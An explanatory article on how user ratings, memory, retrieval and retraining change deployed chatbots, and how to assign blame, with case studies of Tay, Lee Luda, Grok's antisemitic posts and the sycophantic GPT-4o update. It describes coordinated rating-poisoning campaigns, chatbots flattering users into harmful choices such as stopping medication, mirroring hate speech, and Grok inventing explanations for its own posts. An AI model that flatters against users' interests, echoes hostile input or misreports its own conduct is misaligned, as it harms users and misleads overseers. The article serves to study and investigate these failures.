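# Who is to blame when user feedback changes an AI model for the worse

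## How user feedback can change a deployed model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words come next. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer (the organisation that trains it) sets during training. Developers keep adjusting their models after release, partly using user feedback, which includes thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between two answers, conversation logs, public posts and whether someone came back the next day. This feedback often makes a model better. Sometimes it makes a model worse, and then people disagree about whether to blame the developer that used the feedback, the people who gave it, or someone who set out to corrupt it.

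In an invented case, a man with high blood pressure tells a chatbot that his tablets make him tired, that he feels fine, and that he plans to stop taking them. In March, the chatbot replies that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and that he should talk to his doctor first. In April, the developer releases an update trained partly on users' ratings. When he asks again, the chatbot praises him for listening to his body. He stops taking the tablets, and in June he has a stroke. Nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to give that answer, but thousands of users had given a thumbs up to warm, approving replies on many subjects, and a few dozen members of a forum hostile to prescription drugs had agreed to reward any reply that discouraged people from taking them.

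### Six routes from users to the model

User input can alter a model's behaviour by several routes. The April update is an example of one, and the others differ from it considerably in how far the damage spreads and in who let it happen.

User feedback can change a model's behavior most directly within a single conversation. The software gives the model the earlier messages each time it answers, so a user who insists for twenty messages that doctors exaggerate may eventually get it to agree. The model's weights don't change, and the effect is limited to that user and ends with the chat. The user causes the change, but the developer determined beforehand how easily the model gives way.

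Stored memory carries the effect into later chats, because the product saves facts about the user or draws on old conversations and gives them to the model. In questions and answers dated August 10, 2026, published with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google says that Gemini's Memory feature may use sensitive details from past chats, and that a user who wants to exclude an old chat has to delete it. Memory still changes only that user's answers, but the change can last until the user clears the memory or turns the feature off. The developer builds the feature, and the user has some control over it.

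Retrieval lets one person's words affect the answers other people get. When a question comes in, the chatbot searches for documents, and the model uses the results to write its answer. xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, tells consumers that Grok can search public posts on the social network X in real time. A post can then influence the answers to other people's questions for as long as the search keeps finding it. Here too the model's weights do not change. The post's author may never have used Grok, and the decision that matters is xAI's decision to connect the search.

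Retraining on conversation logs changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who uses the new version until the developer trains the change away or retires the model. The developer decides which logs to include, usually with permission that the user gave by leaving a setting unchanged. A model can learn from a conversation without imitating it. Google, for example, has human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better answers for its models to learn from. A terrible conversation can therefore be used to teach a model what to avoid, so finding someone's chat in the training data is weak evidence that it taught the model anything bad.

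Ratings can also serve as a reward signal, a score given to a model's answers during training that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The resulting change affects as many users and lasts as long as a change from any other retraining, but here the developer trains the model to obtain users' approval. The developer also decides how much weight to give that approval relative to everything else.

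The last route involves no training on feedback. In an A/B test, some users get a new version and others the old, and the developer compares their reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trying a candidate model on a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Only the trial group gets the candidate at first, but if the developer launches it, everyone gets it until another version replaces it. People in the trial may influence the launch decision without rating anything, just by using the product more. OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update in April 2025 based on such results and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

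A single click can affect a model in two of these ways. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help both to train a candidate model and to decide whether it launches, the trial is a poor check on any fault that users like.

### From a rating to a changed model

Developers have obvious reasons to want users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list three: the ratings cost nothing, whereas developers have to pay professional annotators; satisfied users are good for business; and ratings promise a model that suits each person better. Ratings come late in the process, though. OpenAI starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and only then moves to reinforcement learning, the stage at which reward signals do their work. A typical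 cycle with thumbs in it runs like this:

1. The current model answers users' questions, and some users click thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. The developer collects the marked answers and trains a second, scoring model on them, which learns to predict from the text of an answer which thumb it would get. The developer needs this predictor because the next step produces answers that no user has seen.
3. The model in training gets a prompt and writes several new answers. The predictor scores each one for likely approval. Other reward signals score the same answers for correctness, safety and so on, and a formula combines the scores.
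4. The training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. It does this over a great many prompts.
5. The developer tests the result and releases it. Users meet the new version and rate it, and their ratings are available for the next cycle.

The developer can change which reply scores higher by changing the weights in the third step's formula, even if users' ratings stay the same. Suppose the model writes two replies to the man with the tablets. The cautious reply scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for likely approval, and the flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total and approval for 20, the cautious reply wins by 8.0 to 5.8. If accuracy counts for 40 per cent and approval for 60, the flattering reply wins by 7.4 to 6.0. The flattering reply wins whenever accuracy counts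 for less than five ninths of the total. OpenAI accepts that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape how a model behaves after training.

The fifth step completes a loop. Williams and colleagues built a small version of this loop with simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the newest model, along with the users' thumbs up and down, and retrained the model on them. They note that companies have also documented real cycles of deployment and retraining. A slight tendency towards pleasing answers can grow in such a loop, because each round starts from a model that already has it.

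How people express a preference also matters. Preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people rated or chose as better, can use either paired comparisons or marks given to single answers. In a paired comparison, someone sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Training then only requires learning to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. Because both answers respond to the same question, the choice reflects how they differ much more than whether the topic was upsetting.

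A thumbs up or thumbs down rates a single answer. A user who gives a thumbs down to a warning about his blood pressure may mean that it was wrong, that it was long-winded, or just that he did not want to hear it, and there is no second answer to compare it with that might show which. Training methods designed for pairs of answers cannot use such ratings directly. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses individually rated answers to make the model more likely to produce answers like the approved ones and less likely to produce answers like the others. They chose it because thumbs ratings are the kind of feedback that companies mostly get for free.

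Each format has its own weakness for tracing responsibility. With pairs, the developer decides which two answers appear, and if both are bad, the user can only pick the less bad one. With thumbs, users choose whether to rate an answer, so the data over-represents people who like to click, including any who have organised to do so. Neither format records what happened afterwards, and the man could have rated the April answer within seconds, two months before his stroke.

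### What developers now do with chats and ratings

AI developers now normally train their models on consumers' conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five services in February 2026 and found the same default. He found the Chinese developer DeepSeek the least clear, because its policy mentions an opt-out without clearly describing where to find it.

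OpenAI says in its current help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that it may train on personal users' content unless they opt out. Anthropic addresses ratings in *Is my data used for model training?* X has a separate setting for people who use Grok inside the social network, which covers their public posts as well as their chats.

| Service | Chats used for training by default? | How a user keeps chats out | What a thumbs click can still do |
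|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on personal accounts | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use Temporary Chat | Put the entire conversation into training |
| Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats | With Keep Activity off, give Google the feedback plus the last 24 hours of chats |
| Claude | Yes, according to Christakis; Anthropic presents it as the user's choice | Switch off "Help Improve Claude", or use incognito chats | Let Anthropic store the entire conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it |
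| Grok | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Make the feedback available for training |

The sources for Claude's row describe the same policy change differently. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic said its August 2025 change gave users a choice. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and had until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, since Anthropic asked every user directly instead of leaving the choice on a settings page, but set the switch to "on" by default. For users who agreed, Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years.

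Google users opt out by turning off Keep Activity, which also stops the service from saving chats in their history. Outside the EU and the UK, people in some regions who use xAI's Grok without logging in cannot opt out. At OpenAI and xAI, opting out affects only new conversations.

The last column of the table bears most directly on blame. Somebody who clicks a thumb probably thinks of it as a comment on one answer, but under these policies the click can also give the developer the surrounding conversation, even if that person has opted out. Christakis criticises ChatGPT and Grok for letting a click silently override the opt-out, and recommends that developers stop allowing it. The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, accepted X's opt-out as lawful and added that users are also responsible for using the available settings. That is reasonable to ask of people protecting their own data,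 but it is a much weaker reason to blame them when a model goes wrong, because the opt-out gives them no say over what the developer does with the chats or how much a thumb will count.

Business customers mostly do not contribute to this training. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, Anthropic's 2025 change does not apply to its commercial services, and xAI excludes business content. So a deployer, an organisation that offers someone else's model in its own product, may give its customers a model shaped by the preferences of people it has never dealt with.

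All these documents describe what a developer may do. They do not establish that a particular chat or rating went into a particular update, and outsiders often cannot check. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero on disclosure of the main sources of usage data behind its model.

### Contribution, fault, blame and liability

The word "responsible" covers several ideas, and when harm comes about through a training process, one can easily apply to someone without the others. Causal contribution is how much a person, group or dataset helped cause the changed behaviour, regardless of wrongdoing. People are at fault when they fall short of the conduct that could fairly be expected of them, given what they knew and controlled. Blaming people means holding a fault against them, and the blame can fall on the wrong people. Liability is a legal duty to pay or answer for harm,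 and the law sometimes imposes it on those who are not at fault.

Suppose the man who stopped his tablets used the chatbot through a pharmacy chain's app. One of the thousands of ordinary raters was a retired teacher who gave a thumbs up to a kind answer about her divorce. Her click contributed very slightly to the model's new manner, but she did nothing wrong. The forum members were at fault because they engaged in poisoning, which means supplying training data or ratings meant to make a model behave badly. They did it as a coordinated campaign, with several accounts acting on a shared plan. If the developer's filters had thrown out all their ratings because the accounts were new, they would still be at fault but would have contributed nothing to the change. A newspaper that found their boasts and held them responsible for the man's stroke would then be blaming guilty people for something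 they did not cause.

The pharmacy chain had tested the March version carefully, and the April update reached its app without notice, so the chain is arguably not at fault. A court might still order it to pay damages if the applicable law holds sellers liable for defective products regardless of care. The developer's staff gave users' approval more weight and released the update without checking how it answered medical questions. They contributed to the harm and were at fault, and this would be true even if no forum had ever looked into their chatbot.

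## Finding out how user input changed the model: Tay, Luda and Grok

The story of the man with the tablets included the causes, but a real investigator starts with only a screenshot of a bad answer and, often, a company's statement that users corrupted the model. The statement could mean that somebody told the chatbot to repeat a slur, or that months of user ratings changed the model's weights. Different people do those two things, and different people could have prevented them, so the investigator has to find out which happened before dividing the blame.

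### How to identify the route

The developer should copy the evidence before repairing anything. It needs the weights of the current model and of several earlier versions, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before every conversation), and the code that combines the prompt with memories, search results and the user's message. If training may have played a part, the developer also needs the training data, a record of which items came from users, the weights in the reward formula, and the launch records. The launch records include test reports, A/B results and the names of the people who approved the release.

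The most useful evidence is often the complete text that the model received just before it gave the bad answer. A published system prompt is no substitute, because other software may add instructions to it. The chatbot's own account of what went wrong is very weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an event whether or not it has any record of it. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025) reports that when someone asked the web version of Grok about a "Heil Hitler" post on X, it first denied the post and then attributed it to a troll account, a security hole and an unauthorised change to its instructions.

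Next, the investigator dates the first bad output, which rules out every change made after it. The first complaint usually comes later than the first bad output, so the investigator searches the logs backwards from the complaint. A jump in bad outputs within hours of a release suggests that the release caused it. If the rate climbs slowly while the weights and instructions stay the same, the cause is more likely something that changes by itself, such as the posts that the chatbot's search finds.

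The investigator then asks the same question again, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the bad answer disappears | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Ask from a new account, in a fresh conversation | Earlier messages or stored memory contributed | The cause is something that all users share |
| Ask in a fresh conversation on the original account, with memory off | The earlier messages or the memory contributed; switching memory back on shows which | Neither is necessary |
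| Switch retrieval off | Retrieved posts or pages contributed | The model can produce the answer without them |
| Restore the previous system prompt and surrounding code | The new instructions contributed | The new instructions are not necessary |
| Run an older model version under the current instructions | The newer version's training contributed | The tendency is older than the update |

Suppose that, with memory and retrieval off, the April chatbot praises a new user for stopping his medication, and the March version given the same instructions does not. The change is then in the weights. The investigator needs the records to find out which kind of training caused it, because the table cannot show this. If the April candidate already gave the flattering answer before its A/B test began, the people in the test did not teach it to do so, though their reactions may have persuaded the developer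 to launch it.

One run of each test is not enough, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model gives the bad answer 2 per cent of the time, a tester who runs the test 50 times has about a 36 per cent chance of missing it (0.98 to the power of 50). With 200 runs, that chance falls below 2 per cent.

Two causes may also do harm only in combination. A chatbot might ignore a hateful post until someone instructs it to match the tone of the conversation, and that instruction might be harmless in a polite conversation. Removing either one would fix the problem, so a company that tests only removing the post will conclude that users caused it. It can avoid this mistake by testing the chatbot with both, with each alone, and with neither.

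### Tay: an attack that Microsoft never explained

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on March 23, 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay chatted on Twitter in the character of a young American woman. Within a day it was posting racist messages and defending Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that some people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing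 it.

Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was, as Statt pointed out in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*. Some of the damage did not depend on Tay learning from users. Tay would repeat a phrase when a user told it to, so a person could dictate a slur, take a screenshot and crop out the request to make the slur look like Tay's own opinion.

Some evidence suggests that Tay did more than repeat what users dictated. eWeek reported that it began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged tweets of its own. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted a promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the same sentence also promised a more personalised experience, which might mean only that Tay stored information about each user, in which case one user's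 abuse would not have affected its replies to anyone else. An offensive tweet that nobody dictated also does not establish that Tay had learned from its attackers, because the language could have come from its original training, or the user could have steered the conversation towards it over several messages.

Microsoft could have tested whether users had changed Tay itself. It could have taken a copy from just before the launch and another from just before the shutdown, sent both the same harmless messages from new accounts, and counted the hateful replies. If only the later copy produced them, users had changed something that all users shared. Microsoft published no such comparison. The public evidence supports the claim that users got Tay to post hateful things, partly by dictation, but how much Tay learned from them, if anything, remains unknown outside Microsoft. Even so, The Korea Herald's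 *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) stated as a fact that users of an anonymous bulletin board had "deliberately trained" Tay to say racist things.

### Lee Luda: other people's private messages

The Korea Herald brought up Tay because something similar seemed to be happening to a Korean chatbot, Lee Luda. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Some of them shared screenshots of sexual conversations with it, and people posted advice on online boards about how to make Luda a "sex slave". Luda also made discriminatory remarks, such as calling lesbians disgusting. Scatter Lab suspended it on January 12, 2021.

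Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied at the time that the harassers had taught Luda to talk like that. He said Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations with users, and that the company planned to use the hostile ones later to teach it what was acceptable.

South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, then investigated where Luda's language had come from. Its findings, summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, support Kim on this point but are otherwise damning. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's relationships using conversations they submitted from the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of those messages, from about 600,000 people. It also built a database of about 100 million messages written by women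 in their twenties, and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

Under that design, a harasser could influence which sentence Luda picked but could not add one to the stock. The sentences came from conversation logs, from messages women had written privately, often to their partners, before Luda existed. An investigator with the database could have searched it for the remark about lesbians and found out whether someone had written it word for word. The regulator's published findings don't cover individual replies, so the link between that remark and the logs is an inference from the design.

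Scatter Lab had tried to filter Luda's replies. Kim told the Korean journalist 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people, collected biased and violent keywords from their conversations, and banned Luda from using them. Some 820,000 people eventually talked to Luda, and Kim admitted that the list was insufficient. A more basic problem is that a keyword list misses replies like "I really hate them", which contain no forbidden word and are offensive only as answers to certain questions.

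Two of Kim's other claims in that interview show why an investigator wants logs. He said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were manipulated or what he called "mosaics". Server records could confirm or refute that, and without them readers have only his word. He also said that Scatter Lab had de-identified its data very strictly, removing all letters and numbers from the database, but the regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The two statements might concern different data. If they conflict, the regulator's is probably more reliable, because it had investigated and Kim was defending his product.

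Luda's evidence was hard to preserve because it consisted of other people's private romantic messages. Three days after suspending the service, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy both the database and the model. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company would delay this until the official investigations had finished. Waiting was sensible, but nobody can now rerun the old Luda.

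In April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The penalty was for eight violations of privacy law, not for what Luda said about lesbians. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in its apps' terms, but the regulator held that nobody could have understood from the clause that their messages would go into a chatbot. The company had also collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

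People whose messages Scatter Lab had used also sued the company. On June 12, 2025, a Seoul court found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain meaningful consent and rejected its argument that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Individual awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won. Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

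### Grok: checking a company's explanation

X users can summon Grok by tagging it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it answered some of them with antisemitic messages. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes Grok's response to an account called Cindy Steinberg, which had insulted children who died in a Texas flood. Grok commented on the Jewish surname, recommended Hitler to deal with the problem, and adopted the name "MechaHitler". The next day Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated.

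On July 12 xAI gave a much more specific explanation. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, reported that the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account on X. The company said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally added some retired instructions to what the model received. The instructions described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and directed it to reflect the tone and context of a post, reply like a human and be engaging.

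xAI said it had identified those lines by ablation, which means removing parts one at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) reproduced that part of the statement. In it xAI concludes that the lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. On this account the route was the current conversation, but a conversation on X contains posts by many strangers, and xAI's software had instructed the model to take after them. The company added that the underlying model was not the cause and that its other services running on Grok models were unaffected.

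xAI's explanation is better than any Microsoft gave for Tay, and parts of it are consistent with each other. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and that the company disabled Grok's replies at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, 16 hours and 13 minutes after 11 p.m. the night before. Engadget put Grok's last public response at 5:43 p.m., but it also reported that Grok kept answering with images for a while after the text stopped.

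The start date is harder to reconcile. After the story broke, people posted other strange Grok replies, some dating back to July 5, according to the Daily Dot. Someone would have to read those early replies to judge whether they were the same kind of thing. If they were, an update on the night of July 7 did not cause them. Another possible cause is a change xAI deliberately made to Grok's public system prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed that line after the Hitler posts, but on July 12 it blamed only the retired instructions. It published no counts from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the retired lines would have done the same damage without the public one. Running the same threads with both, either and neither would show whether they would have.

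It is also doubtful that Grok was only following the thread. Ha reported that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". The Steinberg post was cruel but, as Czopek describes it, not antisemitic, and it was Grok that brought up the surname. Other exchanges fit xAI's account better, such as a user asking which historical figure would best deal with "this problem". CBS News reported that users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. Those posts could have reached the model through its search of X without appearing in the thread, and only a test with retrieval off would separate the effect of the search from that of the thread.

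The claim about the underlying model also needs care. If the hateful replies stopped when xAI deleted three lines, those lines were necessary, but they may not have been sufficient, because a differently trained model might have responded to them only rudely. xAI said on July 8 that it would update the model "where training could be improved". In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and many of the replies were false. It is not public whether any of them were used to train the version of Grok running on July 8. Running an older version with the same retired instructions would be a fair test of whether recent training mattered.

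Independent data help a little. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent. Three annotators read them and found that in most cases, either the user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied the user's abusive tone. So Grok did mirror people, as xAI said, and not only in July, since one insulting reply in the dataset refers to March 17 as "today". The tendency may have had causes beyond the July instructions, or the instructions xAI later retired may still have been in use in March.

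The dataset cannot establish what happened on July 8, when Grok praised Hitler. The classifier found no identity attacks in Grok's replies, even though the dataset covers that day. xAI had deleted posts, the researchers sampled less heavily in July, and they warn that moderation may have removed the worst failures before they could collect them. An investigator who relied on public posts would therefore undercount the harmful outputs they were looking for.

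The launch records would help more than any of this in deciding who was at fault. xAI says it normally tests the model and then the complete Grok account before a change goes live on X, but it has not published test results for the July 7 update. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked whether xAI had followed its usual process for the July 4 release, and whether tests before that release or the May 14 one had shown signs of antisemitism. In a later reply to lawmakers, quoted by Jewish Insider, xAI called harmful biases "failures to be eradicated". Grok's recent history is a reason to press for the records. In February 2025 it avoided naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball. Both times xAI traced the behaviour to someone changing Grok's instructions.

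### How the route changes the verdict

With Tay, most people's first thought is that trolls corrupted a naive machine. If the trolls dictated the tweets, they wrote them, and Microsoft's failure was to let strangers publish under its name. Nobody had poisoned a model, and a filter on repeated phrases would have fixed much of the problem. If Tay learned from them and passed it on to other users, they did poison it, and Microsoft had allowed unreviewed messages from the public to alter a product for everyone. Whoever set out to make Tay hateful is at fault either way. Their contribution to the tweets that nobody dictated is an open question, and a fair verdict has to leave it open. (Whether Microsoft should have expected the attack is a separate argument, about foresight.)

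The first verdict is mostly wrong for Luda. The harassers behaved badly, but they did not supply the chatbot's vocabulary. It came from women who had no part in Scatter Lab's decision to turn their messages into a chatbot's replies, and the company had wronged them. Most of the blame for Luda's remarks therefore falls on Scatter Lab, which chose to use raw private messages as public answers and relied on a list of banned words to make them safe.

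Musk first blamed users for manipulating Grok. Some were certainly trying to, and they are at fault for that. But by xAI's own account, their posts influenced Grok so much because the company's software instructed it to imitate them. xAI can be faulted for carelessness with the update that reactivated those retired instructions. ItFdeliberately chose to include the line about political incorrectness in Grok's public prompt, and if the replies from July 5 turn out to resemble those from July 8, that choice deserves more of the blame.

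## When ordinary ratings teach a model to flatter

Hostile users were involved in the cases of Tay, Luda and Grok, however much or little of the damage they caused. In April 2025 ChatGPT became worse without them. OpenAI trained a new version of its GPT-4o model partly on the thumbs-up ratings users gave to answers they liked, and the people who tried the new version liked it too. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists who later investigated reported that anyone had set out to corrupt the model.

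### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in a single updated model. The April update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it explained more specifically that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI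 called this an early assessment and published no tests that separated the effects of the changes.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes what happened inside the company. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure at OpenAI. But a team called Model Behavior, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

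It isn't clear how specific that warning was. OpenAI said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. It is easier to excuse a company for overriding vague unease than for overriding a specific warning about sycophancy. The messages in the channel would probably show which of these OpenAI did.

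OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its checks before launching HH, so the people who had doubts about the model could not support them with measurements. The problem was already known. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But HH had good scores and a successful A/B test, and OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had liked it. This was weak evidence in its favour, because the model had been trained partly to be liked. The company later called the launch the wrong decision.

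The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The improvement after the prompt change doesn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery, since new instructions can suppress a tendency that came from training.

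OpenAI described the restored version, GG from late March, as more balanced, but GG had problems too. After the HH episode, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

So the flattery cannot have started with HH or with the thumbs signal that OpenAI added for it. User preferences may still have contributed earlier, by another route. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, an article in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. According to people involved, early versions trained heavily on such signals did not improve much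 on internal tests of science or reasoning. The article does not establish that those comparisons made GG sycophantic, but they are an obvious possible cause.

The April update, HH, was live for less than a week, which also limits what can be blamed on it. ChatGPT reportedly encouraged several people's delusions that spring and summer. If it did so in June, the cause was another version, and an investigator who looks only at HH will examine the wrong training run. The same caution applies to the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

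### How a reward mix tips

Simple arithmetic shows how several good changes can add up to a bad one, as OpenAI said they did, though that explanation can sound like an excuse. As with the two replies about blood pressure tablets, the weights decide which answer wins. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.3 on the main signal and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the flattering answer wins once predicted approval carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

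Now suppose the main signal counts for 10 points. One team proposes adding a thumbs signal worth 3 points, and another proposes a return signal, worth 4 points, that predicts whether the user will come back. For simplicity, assume the return signal scores the two answers as the thumbs signal does.

| Signals in the formula | Share based on users' reactions | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
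| Main and thumbs | 3 of 13 points (23%) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Main and return visits | 4 of 14 points (29%) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| All three | 7 of 17 points (41%) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Each team tests its own change, finds that the honest answer still wins comfortably, and approves it. The main signal is still worth 10 points, but its share of the total has fallen from 100 to 59 per cent. OpenAI's actual changes were more varied, since memory and fresher data are not extra reward signals, so they must have interacted in more complicated ways.

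Meta has measured this trade-off on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained three versions of the chatbot with fixed weights on the rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public.

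Hearts went up by 9.7 per cent when training gave them a moderate weight and by 28 per cent when it gave them a high one. The helpfulness score fell by about 4 and 16 per cent respectively, and safety slipped too. The chatbot became more bubbly and said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The high-weight version used "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its answers, up from 0.72 per cent, and sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

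None of this required bad faith, or even many people. Users put hearts on roughly one message in a thousand, so the 28 per cent increase means about three more hearts per ten thousand messages. Meta's researchers also found that their predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom like being refused. A user who gives a heart to a kind message isn't judging factual accuracy or refusals, but the training applies the resulting preference to both.

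### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The arithmetic assumes that users score flattery higher than honesty. The best experimental evidence for this is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In one of them, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply.

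Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted them more. In both the imagined dilemmas and the live chats, they were also about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. But the endorsement did them no good. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the others, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Someone who mistakes flattery for a neutral opinion will sincerely rate it as a good answer.

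The experiment compared endorsement only with disapproval and had no neutral version, so the participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. A developer that trains on ratings can't easily tell the two apart, because either one gives the flattering answer a higher score. A more serious limitation is that people in an experiment fill in a questionnaire when asked, whereas ChatGPT's users click thumbs up or down only when they feel like it.

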